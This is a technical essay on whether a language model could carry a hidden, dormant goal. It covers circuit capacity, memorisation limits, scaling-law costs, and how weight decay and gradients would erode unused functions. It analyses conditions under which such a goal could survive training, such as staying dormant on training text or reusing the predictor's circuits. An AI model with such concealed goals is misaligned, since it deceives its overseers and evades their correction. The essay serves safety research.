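A circuit of width 1,000 would cause a different problem when active. If each of its neurons had six copies, it would use 6,000 of the 10,000 neurons in each layer. The construction blocks noise only because each circuit uses a small part of the network. With more than half the neurons in use, noise could pass through much of the layer, and both the goal's calculations and any predictions made at the same time could fail. To work in such a network, a goal would have to use several narrow circuits or reuse circuits that already help with prediction.

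### A test with rotations

The researchers who devised the construction tested it on a network whose weights they set by hand. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional arrow by its own fixed angle, once per layer for five layers. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of width 4, so the circuits together had a little over twice as many neurons as the network. Each circuit neuron had six copies.

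The first difficulty was that a plain rotation doesn't remove noise, because it turns a very short arrow into another very short arrow, never into zero. The researchers had to give each circuit a switch that was 1 when the circuit was active and 0 otherwise, which took up two of the circuit's four neurons. All the switches worked the same way, so the circuits' weights were correlated, and the part the weights had in common needed a separate embedding.

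With one circuit active, the average circuit did better than guessing the mean for four of the five rotations. With up to three active, it did better for three rotations. The worst cases failed much sooner. Every circuit did better than guessing the mean for two rotations when one circuit was active, and for one rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation for some input.

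The error formulas were accurate while the noise was small. In later layers, noise began to turn on neurons that should have been off. These let through more noise, which turned on more neurons. The researchers called this a seizure. They think it began in the switches of inactive circuits and spread from there. A dormant goal would also need some kind of switch, so its trigger might be the first part to fail in an overcrowded network.

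The predictions held when *Td*²/*D*² was below about 0.004. In a network of this size, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if every circuit neuron had its own network neuron. The theoretical limit, ignoring logarithmic factors, is 62,500. A wider network should fit more circuits than it could without overlap. With 10,000 neurons and circuits of width 10, the same threshold would allow 4,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 without overlap. But the worked example has a value of 0.01, which is outside the tested range where the predictions held, so its error is probably larger than the 0.1 given.

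A better design might fit more circuits into the network. The network had no error-correction layers, and the researchers expected adding them to keep the circuits stable for longer. These layers could correct the switches, which should be either 0 or 1, but not the arrows, which can point in any direction. The researchers also noted that a more specialised design would handle rotations better, but they wanted to test a method that would work for many kinds of circuit.

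### Whether training finds such solutions

A network built by hand shows that a solution exists, but not that training can find one. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a small network that seemed to have found one. It had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with 50 neurons, and most of the inputs were zero at any time. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the other 50.

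Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network's design had accidentally mixed a little of the other inputs into each target answer, and the network gained its advantage by learning this mixture. The advantage grew as the researchers strengthened the mixture, up to a point. Without the mixture, the network did no better than one that ignores half the functions. A network trained with the mixture fell back to that level as soon as the researchers continued its training on clean targets.

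In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, however, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) used clean targets and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them. Heimersheim co-wrote both papers.

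The fourth power matters because it penalises large errors more heavily than squaring does. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors total 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so squared loss favours giving up on one function. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 0.82, so the loss favours sharing. Every power above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried led to sharing.

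The shared solution resembled the sparse constructions. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. To check that the choice of neurons identified the input, the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons. The largest output then always corresponded to the second input.

A predictor's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right token, differs from both of these. It rises without limit as that probability approaches zero, which could favour sharing over ignoring some functions completely. But the loss is computed from the final probabilities, several layers away from most circuits, so the toy results don't settle what happens inside a language model.

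Training can also find a solution very different from the constructions. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three active at a time. With 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, every neuron read every input with one of two weights and contributed to every output. The network spread the work this way even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. With ten or more active inputs, training shifted toward cruder solutions that often failed to compute the ANDs.

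Newgas gave every input and output its own place, and the network had only one layer of neurons that could combine them. Propagation error doesn't appear until the second layer, so the network didn't have to block it in this task. In a preliminary experiment, one of the designers of the 2025 construction added noise to the inputs of a one-layer network to imitate a later layer. The trained circuits then used only a small share of the neurons, which they had not done without the noise.

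Some evidence comes from other networks. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh found that small networks trained in the ordinary way also give each gate its own set of neurons, as in their method. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 Small in which slight changes to the activations barely affected the output, as one would expect with error correction, though they consider this weak evidence. Borobia and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that found signs of error correction for particular features in large language models.

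### Where a transformer may differ

The 2025 construction describes a plain stack of layers. Transformers, which nearly all language models use, also have attention heads and a running total of activations to which each layer adds its results. The running total requires a different embedding. Attention and the rescaling of activations might help remove noise, but the error formulas don't include them.

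Real circuits are also probably less separate and more often active than the theory assumes. About 20% of the neurons in GPT-2's feedforward layers are active at a time, compared with at most 2.4% in the rotation network when one circuit was active and there was no noise. The construction could still apply, because pairs of active neurons can also block noise, but the higher activity makes *z* hard to determine in a real model. Circuits that are often active together would interfere more than estimated, and similar circuits could produce errors that add up instead of partly cancelling.

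A model can also have far fewer independent circuits than things it can do, because different tasks can share a circuit. For example, it may use one circuit for many phrases that end in "Paris", such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Early attempts to break GPT-2 Small's weights into independent parts suggest that a layer rarely has more of these parts than neurons, which is far below the theoretical limit.

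A hidden goal that shared the predictor's circuits in this way might add only a few narrow circuits of its own, with noise close to that of the 0.005% case. But the shared circuits would have to do the goal's calculations as well as the predictor's, sometimes on the same token. The theory assumes each circuit has one input at a time, so it gives no estimate of the errors this would cause.

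## How full a network is, and what a slice of it is worth

The limits on circuits come mostly from theory and hand-built networks. Researchers can measure how much a trained network stores by training it on data whose information content they know exactly. These measurements help show whether a large network has room for an extra function, and how much the network would lose by carrying one if it doesn't.

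### Counting the bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on short biographies of invented people. Each person had a name drawn at random from 160 million possibilities and six random attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A program wrote the biographies, choosing and ordering the sentences afresh each time. A person's employer can't be inferred from their name, so a network can reliably give the employer only if it has stored that fact.

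One person's attributes contain 47.6 bits of information. The name adds a little more, because the network has to learn which of the possible names are in use. For *n* people, the network has stored roughly

stored bits = *n* × (log₂ *N*₀ − *u*_name) + *n* × (log₂ *S*₀ − *u*_attributes)

*N*₀ is the number of possible names and *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. The two *u*s are the network's remaining uncertainty in bits, calculated from its loss on the names and on the attributes. Once the network has learned everything, the only uncertainty left is which of the *n* people comes next, so *u*_name is log₂ *n* and *u*_attributes is zero. For a million people, this gives about 55 bits each, or 55 million bits in total.

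Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the number of bits stored per parameter in networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters. When each person appeared 1,000 times in training, the fullest networks held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the fullest held about 1 bit per parameter. Width and depth made little difference. The networks could also use what they had stored. After learning to answer questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks.

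Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They calculated how many bits were needed to encode the strings using the trained network's probabilities, and counted the reduction from the original size as memorised. As they added strings, the total memorised rose to a ceiling. In GPT-style networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83.

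Adapters seem to have a similar capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of about 2 bits per adapter parameter on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. At that rate, the 18,944 parameters of the rank-one adapter that made a model misaligned could hold about 38,000 bits, or less than 5 kilobytes.

### Why the figures differ

Repetition probably explains much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained each network for a million updates on 2,048 strings at a time. Their network with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 strings, and a dataset of that size would have been repeated about 57,000 times during training. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated each biography at most 1,000 times. The varied wording of the biographies is a less likely explanation, since networks trained on one fixed version of each biography stored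 slightly less.

Capacity also depends on the network's design and training recipe. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the definition used for random strings to small two-layer transformers that memorised random answers to four-token questions, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, because training may not find the most compact arrangement.

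Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, doubt that capacity grows in proportion to size. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a list of random facts perfectly. They tuned every training run extensively and repeated each fact up to 40,000 times. For lists of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the list's length. This suggests that earlier experiments underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little.

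However, the width doesn't include the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every entity in the facts. In these experiments, the number of entities grew with the number of facts. If the two grow in proportion, *N* facts contain about *N* log *N* bits and the table contains about *N* log *N* numbers, so the number of bits per parameter is again roughly constant. A logarithmic law couldn't hold for all the parameters together, because a 16-bit parameter can't store more than 16 bits.

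One to four bits per parameter is a reasonable working estimate of a large language model's capacity, but nobody has checked it by filling a model of hundreds of billions of parameters with random data.

### What large models know

Another way to test finished models is to question them about obscure facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, on facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. A better design can help a model reason with fewer parameters, but it can't help the model deduce facts like these.

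Li compared scores with size in 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. The choice of questions probably improved this fit, because Li sorted them using six models of increasing size and dropped those that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one missed.

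The trend over time is harder to explain by the choice of questions. Some researchers have found that the model size needed for a given score on reasoning tests halves about every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed the same trend, factual scores at a fixed model size would have risen by 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models apparently store no more facts per parameter than older ones did.

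The companies behind the leading closed models don't publish parameter counts, so Li estimated them from the scores. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion, and the estimate for Claude Fable 5 was about 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11 trillion. These estimates assume that closed models follow the same line as open ones. They also depend on how often a model declines to answer. Li treats the estimate of only 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8 as a lower bound because later Opus models decline much more often.

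Even the best models correctly answered only 22 to 28% of the hardest questions, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The largest models show no sign of having run out of facts to learn.

### Whether the training text fills the network

The training text contains far more information than the network can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 29 billion bits. If a good predictor still has a loss of 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, the part of the text it cannot predict comes to about 43 trillion bits, roughly 1,500 times what the model could memorise.

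When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. When given more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network short of space has to share information between passages, and so learns general patterns.

Having enough text doesn't guarantee that training will fill every parameter to its limit, because storing a fact takes repetition. The facts that appeared 100 times in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments took up only half the capacity that 1,000 appearances could fill. Song and Ye found that memorising also slows down sharply as a network fills up. In their small transformers, the number of passes through the data needed to memorise it was about

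passes ≈ 12 × exp(11.1*f*)

where *f* is the size of the dataset as a fraction of the network's capacity. Filling a tenth of the capacity took about 37 passes, and filling half took about 3,100. They tested fractions only up to about one half, and on far simpler data than text. But a language model sees most of its training text only a few times, so it could easily finish training with less in its weights than they could hold.

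A frontier model's training text therefore contains enough material to fill the network's capacity, but some capacity may stay unfilled because the material isn't repeated often enough. An extra function that used this spare capacity would displace less of what the model has learned, although some training updates would still have to go toward building the function.

### Capacity goes where it lowers the loss most

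When a network can't store everything, what it stores depends on what else is in the training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares training to packing a knapsack. Each item takes up some capacity and lowers the loss by some amount, and an ideal learner stores the items that lower the loss most per unit of capacity.

Suppose that a fact comes up on a fraction *f* of tokens. Storing one bit of it lowers the average loss by *f* bits. The alternative is to spend that bit of capacity on ordinary web text, where the loss falls with capacity *M* as

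*L*_web = *C* + *A*/*M*^*α*

so that one more bit of capacity lowers the loss by *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1). This is the marginal value of capacity, the fall in loss that one more unit would bring if the network put it to its best use. The ideal learner stores the fact only if *f* is greater than this value, apart from a correction for the share of web text in the mixture. A list of equally common facts should therefore go from almost entirely unlearned to almost entirely learned over a narrow range of sizes or frequencies.

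Gu and colleagues tested this by mixing invented biographies with web text. They trained a 70-million-parameter network on 32 billion tokens and varied the share of the tokens that came from 320,000 biographies:

| Share of biographies | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score about 0.4%, so the network had learned essentially nothing at a share of 20%. Gu and colleagues extended the run at 20% to 512 billion tokens, enough for each biography to appear about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still close to zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, about 1,000 appearances were enough to fill a network, but those networks had nothing else to learn.

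The network was large enough to hold the biographies. At roughly 50 bits each, they contain about 16 million bits, while 70 million parameters at 2 bits each can hold 140 million. When biographies made up 80% of the training data, the same network answered 87% of the questions correctly. When they made up 20%, its capacity was apparently more useful for learning the rest of the data.

Network size had a similar threshold. With the mixture held fixed, accuracy stayed near zero in smaller networks, then rose quickly to above 60% as size increased. The jump came at a larger size when biographies were scarcer. The pattern held when the learning rate and the number of examples in each update were changed, and the loss on the biographies showed the same abrupt change.

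Removing some training data can increase how much a network learns, because how often a fact appears determines whether it is worth storing. A network with 410 million parameters learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 20% of its data. Keeping fewer biographies at the same 20% share made each one appear more often. Accuracy was 1.2% when Gu and colleagues kept 800,000 biographies and 39.8% when they kept 720,000.

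Skills also have thresholds. Gu and colleagues added exercises to a collection of mathematical text, some on finding the slope of a line and others on finding the largest of 30 numbers. The networks went from failing to succeeding over a similarly narrow range of network sizes and data mixtures. There were too many possible exercises to memorise, so the networks must have learned a procedure, and procedures evidently compete for capacity as facts do. The circuits of a hidden goal would also be procedures, so they would probably compete for capacity too.

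### A function that lowers no training loss

An extra function that never helps prediction has a marginal value of zero, so an ideal learner would give it no capacity, however large the network is. A rare fact becomes worth storing once the network is large enough, but a useless function never does, because more capacity always slightly reduces the loss on ordinary text.

This describes the best possible network of a given size, which training doesn't always find. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this by filling seven eighths of the training tokens with junk biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared less than once. The network could learn almost nothing about these people, so they took up hardly any storage. But it stored 20 times less about the people in the useful biographies than it did without the junk, even though each of them still appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances,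 the gap shrank to a factor of 1.3. The junk seems to have displaced learning more than it used up space. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, the loss at 100 appearances fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, probably because the marker helped the network distinguish the text worth learning from.

The knapsack account also assumes that the items don't overlap. A hidden goal that reused the predictor's planning machinery would still not be worth the extra space it took up, but it would take up very little.

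### The price of a slice

The cost of that space follows from how the loss depends on size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the losses of more than 400 language models with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *E* is the loss that no model can avoid. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the group trained. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original coefficients fitted them poorly, because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit is

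*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Only the middle term depends on size. Differentiating it gives the marginal value of a parameter:

−d*L*/d*N* = *αA*/*N*^(*α*+1)

For a network with a trillion parameters, *N*^0.3478 is about 14,900, so the middle term is 0.032 nats. Making the network larger could lower its loss by at most this amount. Multiplying it by 0.3478 and dividing by a trillion gives the rise in loss for each parameter removed, 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats. If an extra function took 10 million parameters away from prediction, the loss would rise by about 10⁻⁷ nats per token.

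The same 10 million parameters cost far more in a small network:

| Parameters in the network | Loss due to limited size (nats) | Share diverted | Excess loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 10% | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 1% | 0.0013 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 0.1% | 0.00006 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.01% | 0.0000025 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.001% | 0.0000001 |

With every tenfold increase in a network's size, losing a slice of a given size reduces performance only about 1/22 as much. The effect shrinks by a factor of 10 because the slice is a smaller share of the network, and by a further factor of 2.2 because the larger network has less left to gain from size.

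Ten million parameters is a generous allowance. It is more than 500 times what the misalignment adapter used, and at 2 bits per parameter it could hold 2.5 megabytes. Even so, in the largest network in the table, a goal of this size would raise the loss more by acting than by taking up space. The goal in the earlier example, which spoils one token in a million, adds 0.000005 nats per token, about 45 times as much as giving up the slice would add.

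### How far to trust the price

The models behind the Chinchilla law had between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, so the figure for 100 million is within the fitted range, while a trillion is about 60 times the upper limit. The choice between the two published fits makes little difference, since the original coefficients give 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ nats for the same slice. The form of the equation is a bigger worry because it adds separate terms for size and data, so a parameter lowers the predicted loss by the same amount however much text the network is trained on.

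Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is wrong. In two large sets of training runs, increasing size and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate effects combined, and the Chinchilla law made its largest errors when one was much larger than the other. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*)^*k*

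With *k* = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. In the paper's own runs, *k* was about 0.31. For runs larger than any used in the fit, the new law reduced the prediction error from 5.2% to 0.7%, although there were only three such runs and the largest model had 10.8 billion parameters.

With their coefficients and 20 training tokens per parameter, diverting 10 million parameters from a trillion-parameter network raises the loss by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats, nearly twice the earlier estimate. Diverting the same number from a 100-million-parameter network raises it by 0.026 nats, slightly less than the earlier estimate. Under this law, the increase is larger when the network trains on more text, but even with unlimited text it is only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats for the trillion-parameter network. Both laws could fail at that scale, but their estimates would have to be too low by a factor of thousands for the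 increase to reach a thousandth of a nat.

The laws compare networks that differed in size from the start of training, so they estimate the effect of losing a slice when the rest of the network has had all of training to adjust. Removing parameters from a finished network does much more damage. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that halving the size of a 32-billion-parameter network raises its loss by about 0.03 nats, whereas removing half of the heads and neurons from the 32B Qwen3 model raised its loss by 0.25 nats. A function that overwrote weights in a finished network could similarly raise the loss more than the table suggests, at least until further training repaired the damage.

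This estimate also leaves out any noise the function adds to other circuits. In the earlier example of a layer with 10,000 circuits, one more narrow circuit raised the loss by an estimated 0.00001 nats, a hundred times the increase from using up the slice of capacity. A trillion-parameter network probably has many more circuits, so each would add a smaller share of the noise, but interference could still raise the loss more than storage does.

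### When only some parameters are active

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Such a model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active on each token, and it isn't obvious which one to use as *N*.

For storing facts, a network's total number of parameters matters more than the number active on each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested networks with 32 experts per layer that used only 8.8% of their parameters on any token. Counting all parameters, ordinary networks stored only 1.3 times as many bits per parameter as these did. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and the active number for 41%. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) draws the same conclusion from two mixture-of-experts models whose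 knowledge of rare words was resilient to heavy rounding.

However, loss depends on computation as well as stored facts, and computation may depend more on the active parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, with 50 billion active at a time. If *N* is 50 billion and the slice comes from weights used on every token, the refitted Chinchilla law gives an excess loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ nats, nearly 60 times the figure for a trillion. The true excess loss is probably between the two. It would also depend on where the function was, since weights in a rarely used expert affect few predictions. A list of aims could be stored in such an expert, but checking for the trigger on every token would need weights that are always active.

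### Full, with little to lose

Removing some of a network's parameters can leave its loss almost unchanged, even when the network has a use for all of them. Under the refitted law, going from 100 million parameters to a trillion lowers the loss by about 0.76 nats, but the last 10 billion parameters, 1% of the network, account for only 0.0001 nats of that. Training has already stored the most useful patterns, and the remaining ones are rare. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) derives this kind of diminishing return in a simple language model from the model's limited width and the uneven frequencies of words.

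The marginal value of a parameter can also be expressed as how often a fact must appear to be worth storing. If a parameter holds 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, storing a fact that comes up on a fraction *f* of tokens lowers the loss by 1.39*f* nats per parameter used. The fact is worth storing when this exceeds the marginal value of a parameter. For a network with 70 million parameters, after the correction for mixed data, the break-even frequency is about once in 400 million tokens. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the network failed to learn biographies that appeared once in 160 million tokens and began to learn them at about once in 107 million. The estimated frequency is therefore three or four times too low, which is fairly close for a formula fitted to different models and text.

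For a network with a trillion parameters, the break-even frequency is about once in 120 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the network would be trained on only 20 trillion tokens, so a typical fact at that frequency would not appear at all. Lack of space can hardly be what stops such a network from learning a fact that appears five times. More likely, the fact appears too few times to be learned, and a larger network learns more facts partly because it needs fewer repetitions. Song and Ye's formula has this property, since the same data take up a smaller fraction of a larger network and so need fewer passes. An extra function would then do harm by slightly slowing the learning of many rare facts, without necessarily displacing any particular piece of knowledge.

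## Whether training would remove a function that does not help

In a trillion-parameter network, diverting 10 million parameters to an extra function raises the loss by about 10⁻⁷ nats per token, but that increase matters only if it affects how training changes the weights. Training makes several hundred thousand small adjustments to one set of weights, each following the gradient, the slope of the loss at the current weights. It never compares a network that has the extra function with one that doesn't, so the function disappears only if these adjustments weaken it.

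### What happens to an unused weight

Developers usually train large language models with a procedure called AdamW. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, write its effect on a weight *θ* at step *t* as follows, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

*θ*ₜ = (1 − *ηδ*)*θ*ₜ₋₁ − *η* × *m*/√*v*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *δ* is the strength of weight decay, *m* is the average of the weight's recent gradients, and √*v* is their typical size. The first term shrinks the weight by a fixed fraction. The second moves it in the direction that lowers the loss, by a distance that depends on how consistent the gradients are and hardly at all on their size.

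The standard weight decay for language models is 0.1. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.99997 at every step. A weight that receives no gradient halves every 23,000 steps, and after 500,000 steps it is about e⁻¹⁵ of its original size, or three ten-millionths. A function that passes through two layers of such weights fades twice as fast, to e⁻³⁰.

In practice the learning rate falls during training. If it falls steadily to zero, the exponent halves, and the weight keeps e⁻⁷·⁵ of its size, about one part in 1,800. The amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the training recipe. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that AdamW's weights are in effect a moving average of recent updates. The average covers roughly the last 1/(*ηδ*) steps, which in this example is 33,000 steps, or 7% of the run. Bergsma and colleagues found that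 the best length for this average is about the whole run at one token per parameter and about 1% of it at a thousand, which suggests roughly a fifth of the run at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Memory, as a share of the run | Unused weight remaining, constant learning rate | Unused weight remaining, learning rate falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 8% |
| 7% | 0.00003% | 0.06% |
| 1% | e⁻¹⁰⁰ | e⁻⁵⁰ |

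A model trained on relatively little text could therefore keep a weakened form of a function it stopped using early in training. A function that forms near the end of training hardly decays, because the learning rate is close to zero by then.

Developers could also leave out weight decay, in which case a weight that receives no gradient keeps its value. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which ordinary language models with a billion parameters were trained on a single pass through 96 billion tokens. The models gained nothing from weight decay and learned faster without it.

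### What holds a weight in place

Weight decay shrinks useful weights too, but gradients push them back, and even weak use can protect a weight. To hold a weight at 0.02 against a decay of 0.1, the term *m*/√*v* has to average only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. This term would be about 1 if every gradient pointed the same way, so the gradients need to favour one direction only very slightly.

If a hidden goal uses the predictor's planning circuit, training on prediction maintains that circuit's weights. Weight decay could then erode only the parts used solely for the goal, such as the trigger, the pointer to an aim and the route to the output.

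Sharing weights is not always enough, though. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) describes a model that multiplies each of three inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its only training example has three inputs of 1 and a target of 3, so any weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly. In every run, the model first reached weights that fit, and weight decay then moved them towards (1, 1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares of any set that fits.

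Suppose the weights that first fit the training example are (2, 1, 0). On the inputs 1, −1 and 0, which never occur in training, the model outputs 2 − 1 = 1. By the end of training it outputs 0. The original response is a small example of a dormant function. It uses two weights that the useful function also needs, but it depends on their difference, and the training example fixes only their sum. Decay therefore preserves the combinations of weights that the training data fix, and a dormant function survives in shared weights only if it depends on those combinations.

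Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, found something similar in small networks trained on addition modulo 31. They measured how much weight lay in directions where small changes do not affect the training outputs. The average was between 5.3 and 8.5 for training methods that led to correct answers on new sums, and between 26 and 135 for methods that led only to memorising.

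They also found that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large compared with the other terms in its update, such as decay. In a language model with 30 million parameters, an older form of weight decay left 24% of the feedforward units nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average size, compared with 0.9% under AdamW. The older form adds the decay to the gradient before dividing by √*v*, which magnifies the decay wherever gradients are small. AdamW applies the decay separately, so it shrinks weights that contribute only a little to prediction less strongly.

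If a goal acts during training, gradients can weaken it as well as decay. If 500,000 steps cover 20 trillion tokens, each step uses 40 million, and a trigger that appears once in a million tokens appears about 40 times per step. If the goal makes the prediction worse each time, the gradients on its private weights consistently point towards weakening it. The average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats per token, but AdamW divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's own gradient. A weight that receives little other gradient would therefore move by nearly the full learning rate at each step, and a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 70 steps. The effect on shared weights would be much smaller, because they also receive much larger gradients from ordinary prediction. To survive, a goal with private weights would probably have to stay dormant on the training text, where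 only decay would act on it.

### Cheaper circuits displace dearer ones

Weight decay can also choose between two circuits that do the same job. The main evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it as a competition under the combined penalty

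loss + (*α*/2) × ‖*θ*‖²

where ‖*θ*‖ is the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares, and *α* sets the strength of decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small norm. The network learns a memorising circuit quickly and a general one slowly, but the general one is more efficient. Once both are present, training can reduce the combined penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other, even though the training answers were already right.

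The loser may only weaken instead of vanishing. In the simplified model that Varma and colleagues analysed, running a circuit at strength *w* takes a norm of *w*^(1/*κ*) × *P*, where *P* is its norm at full strength and *κ* is roughly its number of layers. Two circuits that share a fixed total strength then have a penalty proportional to

*w*₁^(2/*κ*) *P*₁² + *w*₂^(2/*κ*) *P*₂²

With *κ* = 1, the penalty is lowest when each circuit's share of the strength is inversely proportional to its squared norm *P*², so a circuit with twice the squared norm of the other keeps a third of the strength. With *κ* = 2 or more, the penalty is lowest when the more efficient circuit gets all the strength.

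Varma and colleagues tested predictions of this account on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. A memorising circuit should need more norm as the number of examples grows, while a general circuit should not, and both predictions held. There should therefore be a critical number of examples below which memorising needs less norm than the general circuit. When they took networks that had learned to add and trained them further on a small subset of the sums, accuracy on the other sums collapsed, with a sharp threshold in the size of the subset. As predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs settled at middling accuracy, apparently with both circuits active.

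Norm can't be the whole explanation, because *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking without weight decay and with a rising norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists similar results from other groups. Varma and colleagues knew of grokking without weight decay and suspected that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect. How quickly a network finds each solution also matters. Song and Ye found that small transformers learning modular division generalised straight away because they reached the general solution before they could memorise, while larger ones memorised first.

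A dormant function has the lowest possible efficiency, since it takes up norm and adds nothing to the logits on training data. If a reasoner with a hidden goal makes the predictions itself, however, its norm helps produce useful logits, and training removes the goal only if a more efficient predictor can develop in its place or the goal can shrink separately. Varma and colleagues warn that realistic networks contain many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, without the two clear clusters that make grokking so abrupt.

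### Adding up a tiny cost

Over 20 trillion tokens, an excess loss of 10⁻⁷ nats per token adds up to 2 million nats. An ideal Bayesian learner comparing two networks that differ by this amount would multiply the odds in favour of the better one by e to the power of 2 million. For the two to end up equally probable, the worse network would need a prior advantage of about 2.9 million bits, the size of a 360-kilobyte file.

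Gradient descent does not compute such a total. In the AdamW example, the weights mostly reflect the last 33,000 steps, during which the excess adds up to about 130,000 nats. Each step is also noisy because it uses only a sample of the text.

To see whether noise would hide the cost, suppose that one number *s* sets the strength of the function and that the excess loss is 10⁻⁷ × *s*². At full strength, *s* = 1, the slope is 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the slope varies by about 0.01 from token to token, the average over 40 million tokens has an error of

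0.01/√40,000,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁶

which is eight times the slope. No single step could register the cost. But consistent pushes add up in proportion to the number of steps, and random ones only in proportion to its square root. Over 33,000 steps, the push would be about 23 times the noise. If the slope varied by 1 instead of 0.01, the noise would be about four times the push, and the cost would have little effect. The figure of 0.01 is a guess, and neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the calculation shows only that noise need not hide so small a cost.

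It also assumes that a slight weakening of the function slightly lowers the loss, which is true of interference. The narrow circuit in the earlier example added 0.00001 nats by passing on noise, and under the same assumptions its slope would exceed the error in every individual step.

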